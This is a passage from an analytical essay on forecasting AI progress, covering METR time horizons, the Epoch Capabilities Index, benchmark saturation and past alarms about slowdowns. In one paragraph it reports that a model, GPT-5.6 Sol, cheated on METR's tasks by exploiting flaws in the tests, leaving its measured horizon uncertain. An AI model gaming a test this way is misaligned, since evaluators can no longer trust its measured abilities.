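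ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR gave harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, their speed would make the longest tasks look shorter than they are for an ordinary professional. METR would then have underestimated the best models' horizons by more than the weaker models', and the true growth would be faster than its figures suggest. Nobody can check this unless METR releases more data.

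The choice of tasks has a larger effect on the trend. When METR changed its collection of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models had not changed. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Over seven doublings, the 34-day difference adds up to about eight months. METR's interval for the 131-day figure runs from 107 to 161 days, which would put the year-long horizon anywhere from March 2028 to April 2029.

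Some other problems were small. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a setting that stops the fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. The correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, equivalent to just over a month of progress. METR had also moved its tests to a new harness. On the same tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes and o3's fell from 94 to 78, though chance differences between runs may explain some of these changes.

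Cheating is a much more serious problem. In June 2026 METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11, 71 or 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. The highest and lowest values are 4.6 doublings apart, or 18 months of progress at the current pace. Neither extreme is obviously right, because a model that exploits a flaw in the test hasn't shown that it can do the task but might have been able to do it without cheating. METR did not consider the figures robust, and none of them is a good starting point for a forecast.

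Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, raised a different objection, that equal multiples of human time may not be equal steps in difficulty. He reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming, as METR does, that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks taking humans about 2 to 30 minutes were nearly equally hard for AI. Extending AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

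Growth did not slow once models got past 30 minutes, which is evidence against the idea that the fast growth since GPT-4 came partly from crossing an easy stretch. Lee gives 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 and implies about 6 hours for GPT-5.2 a year later. That is 3.2 doublings in twelve months, or one every 3.8 months.

### What one new horizon can tell a forecaster

The noise also limits how much a forecaster should learn from a single new model. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) said it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. At the current pace, a 20% gain is about one month of progress.

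If a new model arrives four months after the last one, its horizon should have grown by 1.4 doublings on the fast trend (a doubling time of 89 days) or 0.6 on the slow trend (207 days). The interval for Mythos Preview implies measurement noise with a standard deviation of about 0.7 doublings, so even a measured gain of exactly 0.6 would favour the slow trend by less than 2 to 1. After a year, the two trends differ by 2.3 doublings, and a result exactly on the slow trend would favour it by more than 200 to 1, provided that METR still has tasks hard enough to measure the model.

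A period with no new high point is even weaker evidence, because it may only mean that METR didn't test the best models. METR has limited capacity and skips some releases. After its May 2026 update, its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the models without a time horizon.

### Exponential growth or something faster

All of these dates assume that every doubling takes the same amount of time. METR compared an exponential trend with a straight line and with a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The exponential fitted much better than either for models released up to March 2025. METR also rejected a logistic trend, in which growth eventually levels off, because it had seen no sign of slowing and small differences in early data can lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

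There is a good theoretical reason to expect faster growth eventually. People can work on projects of almost any length by planning, noticing mistakes and learning as they go. An AI that could do everything people can would therefore have an infinite horizon, but a horizon with a constant doubling time never becomes infinite. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, a discussion of the original paper, a co-author said the paper left out a forecast with accelerating growth because it would have been too speculative, as nobody knew whether progress would speed up by 10% or 20% per doubling.

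That difference matters a great deal. If each doubling takes a fraction r less time than the last, n doublings take:

T × (1 − (1 − r)^n) / r

where T is the length of the first. With T at four months, seven doublings take 28 months at a constant pace, 21 months if r is 10% and 16 months if r is 20%. The year-long horizon arrives in July 2028, December 2027 or July 2027. The horizon becomes infinite after T/r months, which is July 2029 if r is 10% and November 2027 if it is 20%. If each doubling instead took 10% longer than the last, the year-long horizon would slip to May 2029.

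An infinite horizon on METR's tasks wouldn't by itself be AGI. The formula surely fails before that point, because no company can make infinitely many improvements in a few months. Still, the choice of r can dominate a forecast. In the AI Futures Project's model, the equivalent setting can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

The data can't yet show whether the doubling time is shrinking. From 16 hours in March 2026, the horizon would reach 64 hours in November with a constant doubling time, 69 hours if r is 10% and 78 hours if r is 20%, which are much too close to tell apart. By July 2027 the three values would be about 260, 460 and 2,400 hours. Even a noisy test should be able to distinguish 2,400 hours from 260, so forecasters who expect rapid acceleration should know by then whether they were right.

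### The horizon that would amount to an automated coder

A year-long horizon matters only if AI gains an important capability at that point. The usual candidate is the automated coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. Kokotajlo used to think this would take a three-year horizon and now thinks one year is enough. That change removes 1.6 doublings from the forecast, or about six months at the current pace, without any new model.

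Arguably, a much shorter target, such as a one-month horizon, could be enough. Engineers rarely work for a year without feedback. They split a project into pieces that take days or weeks, and an AI that could split the project and do each piece well might complete it. METR already excludes work that divides trivially, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a 1,000-hour task. In a true year-long task, later steps depend on what is learned in earlier ones, and a software company may have few such tasks.

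METR measures a task's length by how long it takes people who are new to the project. An AI with a year-long (2,000-hour) horizon may therefore match only a few months of work by an engineer who already knows the code. METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. AI agents did worse on its messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. In October 2026, agents inside OpenAI succeeded at only 46% of real research tasks lasting two to four hours, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026).

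A company would be unlikely to replace its engineers with a system that fails half the time, unless it could easily check the results and run the system again. That may be realistic for programming with good automatic tests, but if the system made a bad decision about what to build, the company might not find out for months. The 80% horizon therefore seems to match the milestone better than the 50% horizon does, though even 80% may be too low for some work.

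If the time horizon doubles every four months, someone who thinks a one-month horizon at a 50% success rate is enough should expect the automated coder in May 2027, while someone who requires three years at 80% should expect it in November 2029. They agree about every model and about the trend, so the two-and-a-half-year gap comes entirely from the horizon and success rate they require.

More data of the same kind won't resolve this. Timing one person on a 2,000-hour task takes a year, so METR would have to estimate how long such tasks take instead of measuring a year-long horizon the way it measured shorter ones. Forecasters could learn more by watching whether companies still need engineers as the horizon passes a month. On most of these trends, it does so in the first half of 2027.

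The automated coder is also still some way from AGI. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post*, an early response to METR's original results, split the forecast into the time until AI could do one-month programming tasks and the time from then to AGI. With the time horizon doubling every three and a half months, the first part came to 23.8 months. Adding a guess of two years for the second gave 2029, and assuming that realistic tasks would follow the older trend of doubling every seven months added another two years. The second part remains a guess, but the first has held up well so far. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon was 40 hours in September 2026, a doubling time of 3.6 months gives a one-month horizon in April 2027, only slightly later than forecast.

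Horizons in other fields give some idea of how long the second part might take. When METR applied its method outside software, it found similar horizons for mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen, partly because the models saw poorly. METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. It also found roughly exponential growth in other fields. If the horizon for visual computer use stays 40 to 100 times shorter than the one for software, and both double every four months, visual computer use will reach any given horizon 21 to 27 months after software does.

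METR's latest tests suggest that judgement may be further behind. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude, and each order of magnitude takes 13 months at the current pace. A field with a horizon a thousand times shorter than software's would be more than three years behind it.

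## Capability indices and benchmark scores

METR's time horizon covers mostly programming work, and METR has few tasks hard enough for the newest models, so forecasters also follow indices that combine scores from many benchmarks. A single benchmark rarely lasts long enough to show a trend, because the best models eventually score so high that the test no longer separates them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate in this way within one to three years. It built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to compare models over longer periods.

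### How the index works

Epoch gives each model a capability, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. The expected score is then:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model should score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability, and the benchmark's slope sets how quickly the score changes on either side of that point. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores it has collected. GPT-4 and a model from 2026 may have no useful test in common, because the old tests are too easy for the newer model and the new tests are too hard for GPT-4. Models released between them took some of each, so Epoch can place both on the same scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, calls this stitching. The calculation uses no release dates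 or compute figures, yet the estimated capabilities rise in a roughly straight line over time.

The slope explains why some benchmarks saturate suddenly even when capability rises at a constant rate. Suppose two benchmarks both have a difficulty of 145, but one has a slope of 0.3 per point and the other 0.1. A model with an ECI of 150 would score 82% on the steep one and 62% on the shallow one, and a model at 160 would score 99% and 82%. Going from 10% to 90% takes about 15 points of capability on the steep benchmark and 44 on the shallow one. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, that is about one year for the steep benchmark and three for the shallow one, close to the lifespan that Epoch reports.

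Epoch AI set the index's arbitrary scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, so a point is a twentieth of the difference between those two models. In theory, a 10-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but not necessarily equally useful. The scale has no maximum and no score that corresponds to AGI, so a forecaster needs another argument to estimate an AGI date from the trend.

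Epoch requires at least four benchmark results before it scores a model, and every new result can slightly change the scores of older models. A specialised model may get a low score despite being capable in its own field. Developers can also tune their models for particular benchmarks or report only flattering results. Epoch runs its own tests and uses independent leaderboards, which reduces the effect of selective reporting but not of tuning.

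### The frontier since GPT-4

The table shows selected models that set a record on the index, with the value of Epoch AI's trend line on each model's release day. The score for GPT-6 Astra comes from Epoch's September 2026 assessment, and the other figures come from data Epoch collected up to 1 September.

| Model | Released | ECI | Trend line |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 123.0 |
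| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 129.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | 131.1 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 141.0 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 154.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 158.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 |
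| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 165.3 |

Epoch AI looked for the date on which the trend in the best score changed, and found that the score had grown about 90% faster since April 2024. Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI Data* gives the rates as roughly 8.2 points a year before the change and 15.5 after. Epoch's newer analysis separates the models by type. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in a long series of written steps before answering, have raised the best score by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models. The trend line for reasoning models also starts almost 5 points above the line for other models in September 2024, a jump equal to about nine months of progress at the other models' rate. The 15.5 figure is probably higher than 14 because a trend line starting in April 2024 includes that jump.

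Since then the top score has risen steadily. All 13 reasoning models that set a record up to June 2026 were within about 2 points of the trend line. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was 1.7 points above the line, so it continued the trend on this index.

For the November releases, the trend line predicts a value of about 168, with a 90% prediction interval from about 164.5 to 174. GPT-6 Astra's 167 is inside that interval, so even a November model that only matched September's record would fit the trend. The developers do report improvements. OpenAI's new model gained 5.2 percentage points over GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on the programming benchmark FrontierSWE v2, up from 56.3% for Fable 5.1,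 according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. These gains suggest that progress hasn't stopped, but a few scores chosen by the developers aren't enough to show where either model falls relative to the trend line.

The interval is nearly 10 points wide, about what normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 3 points would produce. That was the smaller of the two noise levels in the earlier worked example, so one release's score on this index should change the odds by roughly the amount shown there for that level.

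The index can also be used to check the time-horizon forecasts. When Epoch launched it, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 130 days. The scores and horizons of GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6 imply about 3.75 points per doubling, or one doubling every 98 days. Extended from Opus 4.6, which has a 12-hour horizon, Epoch's trend line would reach the equivalent of a year-long horizon in July 2028 on the first conversion and November 2027 on the second. The first date matches the earlier central estimate, but this is only modest support because both measures rely heavily on programming and on the same companies' models.

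### Testing for acceleration

It is easy to draw a bend through a noisy chart, so a better test is whether the bend helps predict new data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applied this test to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, which allows a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

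Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a single straight line. Another used separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and a third allowed a bend at the point that best fit the data. The other five could accelerate: a line with a logarithmic term, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential and a hyperbola.

Epoch fitted each curve to the early data only and compared its predictions with later models. Then it added one observation to the early data and repeated the test. The main score was the typical error over the following six months. Epoch also removed observations to see whether the best-scoring curve depended on a single AI model. It repeated the analysis with four ways of selecting the data, one of which prevents frequent small releases from looking like faster progress.

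Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across those three, a pair of separate lines performed best, with a sudden jump for reasoning models and then growth two to three times as fast as before. On WeirdML, a single straight line performed best. Epoch suggests that companies had not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at WeirdML's restricted conditions, but it also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a change.

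Reasoning may not be the whole cause. Over the same few months, companies also began using more compute for each answer and relying more on reinforcement learning, and Epoch's data can't separate the effects of these changes.

The important question for AGI forecasts is whether progress changed pace once in 2024 or began to accelerate continuously. The study doesn't settle this, because several of the ever-steeper curves predicted almost as well as the two lines. Epoch's current line would reach about 212 by the end of 2029. If the index instead gained 17 points in 2027 and the yearly gain then grew by a fifth each year, it would reach about 232. The two paths would differ by less than 1.5 points after six months, well within the usual scatter, but by almost 20 points after three years. A six-month prediction test can therefore do little to show which is right.

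The study also has the benefit of hindsight. A forecaster who fitted any of these curves in mid-2024 would have missed the step that September, and forecasters today could also miss the next change, in either direction.

### The Mythos Preview jump

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview looked like it might be another such change. Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15.5 points a year on the company's own version of the ECI, which includes internal benchmarks. With Mythos Preview included, the rate rose to 28.8 points a year if the new trend began with Opus 4.5, or 67.4 if it began with Opus 4.6. Neither figure was reliable, because moving the starting point by one model more than doubled the estimate. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd read Anthropic's chart as showing about six months of progress in two months, or in three after allowing for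 a delay before full release.

Others disputed that anything unusual had happened. Ramez Naam converted Anthropic's figures to Epoch's scale, which put Mythos Preview at about 161. Epoch's trend line was at 159.5 at the time, with an interval of about 157 to 164, so the model was on trend. According to Todd, 161 was probably slightly too high, because Anthropic had set its scale using the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

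That mistake can't explain the jump on Anthropic's own chart, because a stretched scale exaggerates the earlier gains as much as the latest one. The new model still represents six months of progress at Anthropic's previous rate. Anthropic had been behind: Epoch gave Opus 4.6 a score of 155.0 in February, about 2 points below the line. Moving from there to slightly above the line was a large advance for Anthropic, even though the new model was ordinary progress for the frontier.

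Todd thought the most likely explanations were chance, including this kind of catching up, and an unusually large increase in training compute. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests it was perhaps five times as large. Anthropic could not keep repeating such an increase. Todd did not rule out that models were learning general skills for long tasks, in which case the faster pace should continue.

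Todd also named two tests that would help settle the matter. The first was METR's time horizon for Mythos Preview. A sustained jump implied an 80% horizon of around 6 hours, but METR measured about 3.1 hours, still roughly three times the horizon of Opus 4.6. The second was whether the next one or two big releases would also be above trend on the ECI. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra all were, but by less than 2 points each. If Anthropic had continued to gain 28.8 points a year from 161, Fable 5 would have scored about 166 in June, but Epoch gave it 162.5.

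The frontier line therefore shows no second change of pace so far. Anthropic's own progress may still have accelerated, as METR concluded in November. If it has, and Anthropic stays at the frontier, Epoch's line should steepen in 2027.

### Hard tests that fell quickly

Scores on individual benchmarks have moved far more sharply than the index. On ARC-AGI-2, the second edition of the ARC Prize Foundation's puzzles, GPT-5 scored 9.9% in August 2025. By December, OpenAI was reporting 52.9% for GPT-5.2, according to *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (Buntz, 2025). In March 2026, the foundation released ARC-AGI-3, which uses games whose rules the player has to work out. The best model scored 0.5% at launch, Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September under the standard conditions.

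Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch's mathematics benchmark, rose in a similar way. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports scores below 10% for Claude Opus 4.5, about 75% for GPT-5.5 and 88% for Fable 5. In September, OpenAI claimed a score of 98% in *GPT-6 Astra*.

Much of the rise from 10% to 88% on FrontierMath Tier 4 reflects steady progress on a benchmark where scores climb quickly with capability. Opus 4.5 and Fable 5 are 12.5 points apart on the ECI, or about eleven months of progress at the current rate. A logistic slope of about a third per ECI point is enough to turn that difference into the rise in scores. Epoch uses FrontierMath in calculating the ECI, so the comparison is partly circular, but the index also depends on many other tests. Someone who already expected the index to keep rising had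 little reason to change their AGI forecast when Tier 4 scores rose.

The harness can affect a benchmark score as much as the model does. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard harness and 99.9% in a different one on the same day. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains that the standard harness discards the model's reasoning after every move, while the other keeps it. The change added 37 percentage points, more than the difference between Opus 5's 30% and Astra's 62.7%. A forecaster who compared Opus 5's score with Astra's 99.9% would credit the new model with a 70-point gain, over half of which came from the harness.

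The 62.7% score is better for measuring a trend because it allows a fair comparison between companies' models. The 99.9% score, which Astra achieved with memory of its earlier reasoning, is arguably better for judging what the best available system can do. A person playing the game would also remember their earlier reasoning, and a system doesn't have to forget its own to count as AGI. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that, with this memory, Astra also used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

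Differences in running cost can also make the record misleading. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored nearly 80% on ARC-AGI-1, the first edition of the benchmark. GPT-5 scored 65.7% eight months later. The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI* reports that the preview cost far more to run and that the version of o3 OpenAI eventually released did worse than the preview.

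Errors in a test can hide progress, which then appears all at once when the errors are corrected. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected FrontierMath after addressing errors in 42% of the problems. If the answer key is wrong for a fifth of a test, a model that solves every problem scores 80%, and correcting the key raises its score by 20 points without any new model. FrontierMath's Tier 4 now has 43 problems, so the 13-point difference between Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 is about six problems.

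Contamination, where a model has seen the test questions or close copies in training, is harder to detect. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks on software, but noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports only 39% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. The difference doesn't prove contamination, because the new problems may be harder, but it shows that a perfect score is a poor guide to performance on new problems of the same type. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have retained the private questions. Fable 5's rank on other benchmarks depended on whether testers counted refused questions as failures or let another Claude model answer them.

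Even a broad index can give a misleading first impression, because the same release can look like a major advance or a disappointment depending on which tests the index includes. Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Astra at 53 on the latest version of its Intelligence Index, tied for first place and 6 points above OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On an older version, according to noze, Astra scored 61.2, only 0.3 points above Sol and behind three Anthropic models.

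### Checkable tasks and general ability

Almost all of these benchmarks have the bias Naam pointed out towards tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration it found is mostly in programming and mathematics and may not extend to tasks whose results are harder to verify. Progress on WeirdML has not accelerated, which suggests that the acceleration may not extend even to all programming.

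The rapid saturation of hard tests is therefore good evidence that AI will soon handle most well-defined tasks with checkable results, including many that experts designed to resist it. This should raise the odds of an automated coder more than the odds of AGI, because much of software development is checkable, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI requires strong performance in every mainly non-physical occupation.

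There is some evidence of wider improvement. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1. Hindustan Times reports Anthropic's claim that the model's robot skills improved even on tasks it had never been explicitly trained to do. GPT-6 Astra scored close to Fable 5.2 on FrontierSWE but only 29.8% on RoboDojo, so models with similar programming scores can differ widely in other abilities.

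Learning from experience may be another weak area. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that AI struggled to improve through repeated attempts at a complex board game. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 result two months later shows that at least one model can efficiently learn the rules of simple new games. However, the benchmark's environments are closed and predictable, so they are a limited test of learning on the job.

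A single index hides differences between fields. Epoch publishes separate scores for some fields, and a model that scores 155 overall can perform like a 160 in mathematics. The ECI could therefore rise for years without showing whether models had improved in the weak fields that would keep them from qualifying as AGI.

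## What a gap or a disappointing release shows

People say AI progress is slowing when months pass without a better model, when a new model is only slightly better than the last, or when capability rises less in a year than it used to. Only slower yearly improvement bears directly on when AGI arrives. Long waits and small steps depend heavily on how often companies release models, and both can happen while the yearly rate of improvement stays the same or even rises.

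### Waits, steps and yearly rates

GPT-4 scored 126.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in March 2023, and GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025. That is a gain of 24 points in 29 months, or about 10 points a year. Someone who used only those two models would have seen a single large jump. Nine other models set records in between, so the frontier rose at the same yearly rate but in ten steps that averaged 2.4 points each. The smallest step was 0.3 points, from GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus. The largest was 6.6 points, when o1-mini, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, overtook Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

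The average size of a step is the yearly rate multiplied by the time between records. At 14 points a year, the average step is about 2 points if a record comes every seven weeks, 7 if it comes every six months, and 14 if it comes once a year. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes the recent jumps as faster but smaller than those of GPT-4 and the first reasoning models, as we would expect if competition shortened the time between records.

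Small steps are also hard to measure. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, about three times as wide as a typical step. Fable 5 beat the previous record by 0.8 points, which could easily be due to chance.

A change in how often companies release models can temporarily distort the yearly rate too. If a company releases one model a year, its best public model is six months old on average, and so about 7 points behind what it could release. With a release every seven weeks, the average lag is about 1 point. Switching from yearly releases to this faster schedule would raise the average public score by about 6 points, once, even if research didn't speed up. Switching back would lower it by the same amount and look like a slowdown. Epoch AI allowed for this effect when it tested for acceleration, and still found that progress had sped up.

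### How long a wait is unusual

The record on Epoch's index changed 17 times from February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, to June 2026, when Fable 5 took the lead. Models held the record for a median of about seven weeks, according to The Decoder, and a mean of 7.4 weeks, based on Epoch's release dates.

Suppose that new records come at random, at a constant average rate of one every seven weeks. The chance that a given wait lasts longer than t weeks is then:

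P(wait > t) = exp(−t / 7)

For 20 weeks, this gives about 6%. The chance that at least one of 17 waits lasts that long is 1 − 0.943^17, or about 63%. So someone who followed AI throughout the period should have expected at least one gap of nearly five months, even if the pace of progress had not changed.

This calculation is simplified, because companies plan their releases and respond to their rivals. The real waits varied much less than random ones would. The longest lasted 104 days, just under 15 weeks, while OpenAI's o1 held the record. If we instead fit a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for waiting times, to the average and spread of the real waits, a given wait has only about a 0.5% chance of exceeding 20 weeks, and the chance that at least one of 17 waits does is about 7%. A five-month gap now would be more surprising than the simple calculation suggests, though the cause might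 be a change in companies' plans.

The formula from the second section shows how much a gap should move a forecast. Suppose records would come half as often in a real slowdown, once every 14 weeks. Under the simple random model, a wait of more than 10 weeks is twice as likely in a slowdown as otherwise, and a wait of more than 20 weeks is about four times as likely. Even these ratios are probably too high, because a company whose research has slowed can keep to its schedule and release smaller improvements.

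Long waits have not been a sign of weak progress so far. O1-mini added 6.6 points after an 84-day wait, and o1 added 6.0 after 96 days, the two largest gains in the whole period. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came 104 days after o1 and added only 2.0 points, but OpenAI's o3 added another 2.4 points 16 days later.

### The year after GPT-4

GPT-4 led the index for almost a year, far longer than any model since. Claude 3 Opus then passed it by only 0.3 points. An observer in early 2024 could reasonably have concluded that GPT-4 was close to the limit of what this kind of AI could do.

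But other companies were improving quickly during that year. The best score outside OpenAI in Epoch's data rose from 109.7 for Meta's LLaMA-65B in February 2023 to 119.5 for Anthropic's Claude 2 in July and 126.5 for Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. GPT-4 was also about 3 points above Epoch's trend line for models without reasoning, which put it roughly half a year ahead of the trend at the time, so part of the flat year that followed was the trend catching up with it.

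Measurement error may explain some of the rest. Epoch's interval for the original GPT-4 runs from 120.8 to 130.1, and the version OpenAI released in June 2023 scored only 121.9. If the original was no better than that version, the record rose by more than 4 points during the apparent standstill.

Even so, this is the closest thing to a real slowdown in the period. The record was below Epoch's trend line from September 2023 until September 2024, when the first reasoning models arrived. It then rose quickly, and by the end of February 2025 it was 16 points higher than a year earlier.

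### The scaling wall of November 2024

In November 2024, news reports claimed that scaling had hit a wall. They were mainly about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text by training on an enormous amount of it. Companies had improved their models for years by using more data and compute in this stage, but the reports said the gains were shrinking. If pretraining were the only source of progress, AGI would presumably take much longer.

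Two measures of AI progress were already rising faster when the November reports appeared. Epoch AI's analysis dates the acceleration in its index to April 2024 and finds that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October. Todd calls it ironic that the faster trend began while people were saying pretraining had hit a wall. Nobody could have been confident of the change in November, because it takes many later models to establish a new trend.

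The evidence became much clearer within weeks. In December, OpenAI released o1 and demonstrated o3. The forecaster Peter Wildeford writes in *GPT-5* that o3's benchmark results were well beyond what people had expected, although the eventual release was slow and underwhelming by comparison. By the end of November 2025, the record had risen 16 points in a year.

The reports may well have been right about pretraining. The mistake was to treat one method's limits as the limits of AI progress.

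### GPT-4.5 and Llama 4

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 without the step-by-step reasoning of o1. GPT-4.5 scored 137.6, 5 points below o1 and 4 below o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model. To people who still judged progress by the size of the latest model, this seemed to confirm that progress had stalled.

GPT-4.5 disappointed mainly because reasoning models had already overtaken it. It was 2 points above Epoch's trend line for models without reasoning, and it improved on GPT-4 by 11 points in just under two years, which is about the usual pace for models of that type.

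Meta's Llama 4, which followed in April, was a different kind of failure. Its Maverick version scored 133.0, almost the same as a model the Chinese company DeepSeek had released in December, and nearly 12 points below Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was less than a week old. In July 2024 Meta had been only 1 point behind the record. Over the next eight months, its best score rose by 4 points, while the record rose by almost 15.

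Meta had therefore slowed down while the frontier kept advancing. Ten days after Maverick's release, OpenAI's o3 scored 147.1. A year later, the record was 14 points higher than when Llama 4 came out, and Meta's Muse Spark had cut the company's deficit to 6 points. A bad release from one company matters to a forecast of when the first AGI arrives only if the other companies have the same problem.

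### GPT-5

GPT-5 was the most important of these disappointments, because its name led people to expect another leap like GPT-4 and because forecasters changed their timelines after it. Wildeford called it "a small step for intelligence, a giant leap for normal people" in a subtitle.

The scores support both halves of that description. A subscriber who moved from o3-pro, the previous record holder, got a model that scored 2.5 points higher, while one who moved from GPT-4o (which had no reasoning mode and scored 129.4 in its November 2024 version) got a model that scored almost 21 points higher. The people most likely to write about AI had usually tried the newest models, so they saw one of the smallest improvements.

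Epoch AI compared GPT-5's advance over GPT-4 with GPT-4's advance over GPT-3, using benchmarks that people cared about in each period, and found dramatic improvements in both. On the capabilities index, GPT-5 was within 0.1 points of the trend line, almost exactly where a forecaster should have expected it to be from the previous year's progress.

Greenblatt still had good reason to update, but he explained on Redwood Research's blog that GPT-5 was mostly the prompt for his change and the evidence came from the year as a whole.

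People's standards also rise as they get used to better models. Rzeczpospolita's *ChatGPT kiedyś odpowiadał lepiej?* reports on a study by Zihan Chen, Di Zhu and Lei Nico Zheng, who analysed more than 1.2 million votes from Chatbot Arena. Users of the website compare answers from two anonymous models and can vote that both are bad. For the same pairs of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, or about 21 points a year. Returning users became harsher, and new users' first votes were 11.6 points more critical than those of newcomers a year earlier. The pattern held across languages and levels of difficulty.

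Dissatisfaction across all models on the site rose only from 19.4% to 20.6% over the whole study, from May 2023 to August 2024. New models must have improved about fast enough to keep up with users' rising standards. So complaints can hold steady even when models improve substantially, and a company that released no improvements for a year would probably get many more of them.

### How often the alarms were right

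The table shows how much the record score on Epoch's index rose in the year before and the year after each alarm. The first figure covers only the eleven and a half months from GPT-4's release to the alarm.

| Alarm | Gain in the year before | Gain in the year after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 barely surpassed, end of February 2024 | 0 points | 16 points |
| Reports of a scaling wall, end of November 2024 | 10 points | 16 points |
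| GPT-4.5 and Llama 4, early April 2025 | 18 points | 14 points |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 20 points | 12 points |

None of the four alarms preceded a stall. The average gain in the year after each alarm was just under 15 points, about the same as the trend. The gain in the year after GPT-5 was 12 points, but counting four more weeks would raise it to 17, because GPT-6 Astra came out at the start of September 2026.

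The last two rows show smaller gains after the alarm than before it. The earlier gains included the one-off jump from the first reasoning models, so some slowdown was likely. On this index, a sceptic in August 2025 would have been right to predict a slower year ahead but badly wrong to predict a plateau.

Four cases are too few to show that such alarms are always false. Laplace's rule of succession estimates a probability from a short record by adding one success and one failure to the cases observed. None of the four alarms preceded a real slowdown, so the rule gives a 1 in 6 chance that the next one will. Because the years in the table overlap, the four cases amount to only about two independent tests, which would raise the chance to 1 in 4.

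Forecasters should not add either figure to their existing estimates, because a slowdown could begin in any year, with or without an alarm. An alarm would justify an update only if alarms were more common before slowdowns than at other times. They have come both after a year with almost no gain and after a year with a gain of 20 points, so they have been of very little use to forecasters.

### The disappointments of late 2026

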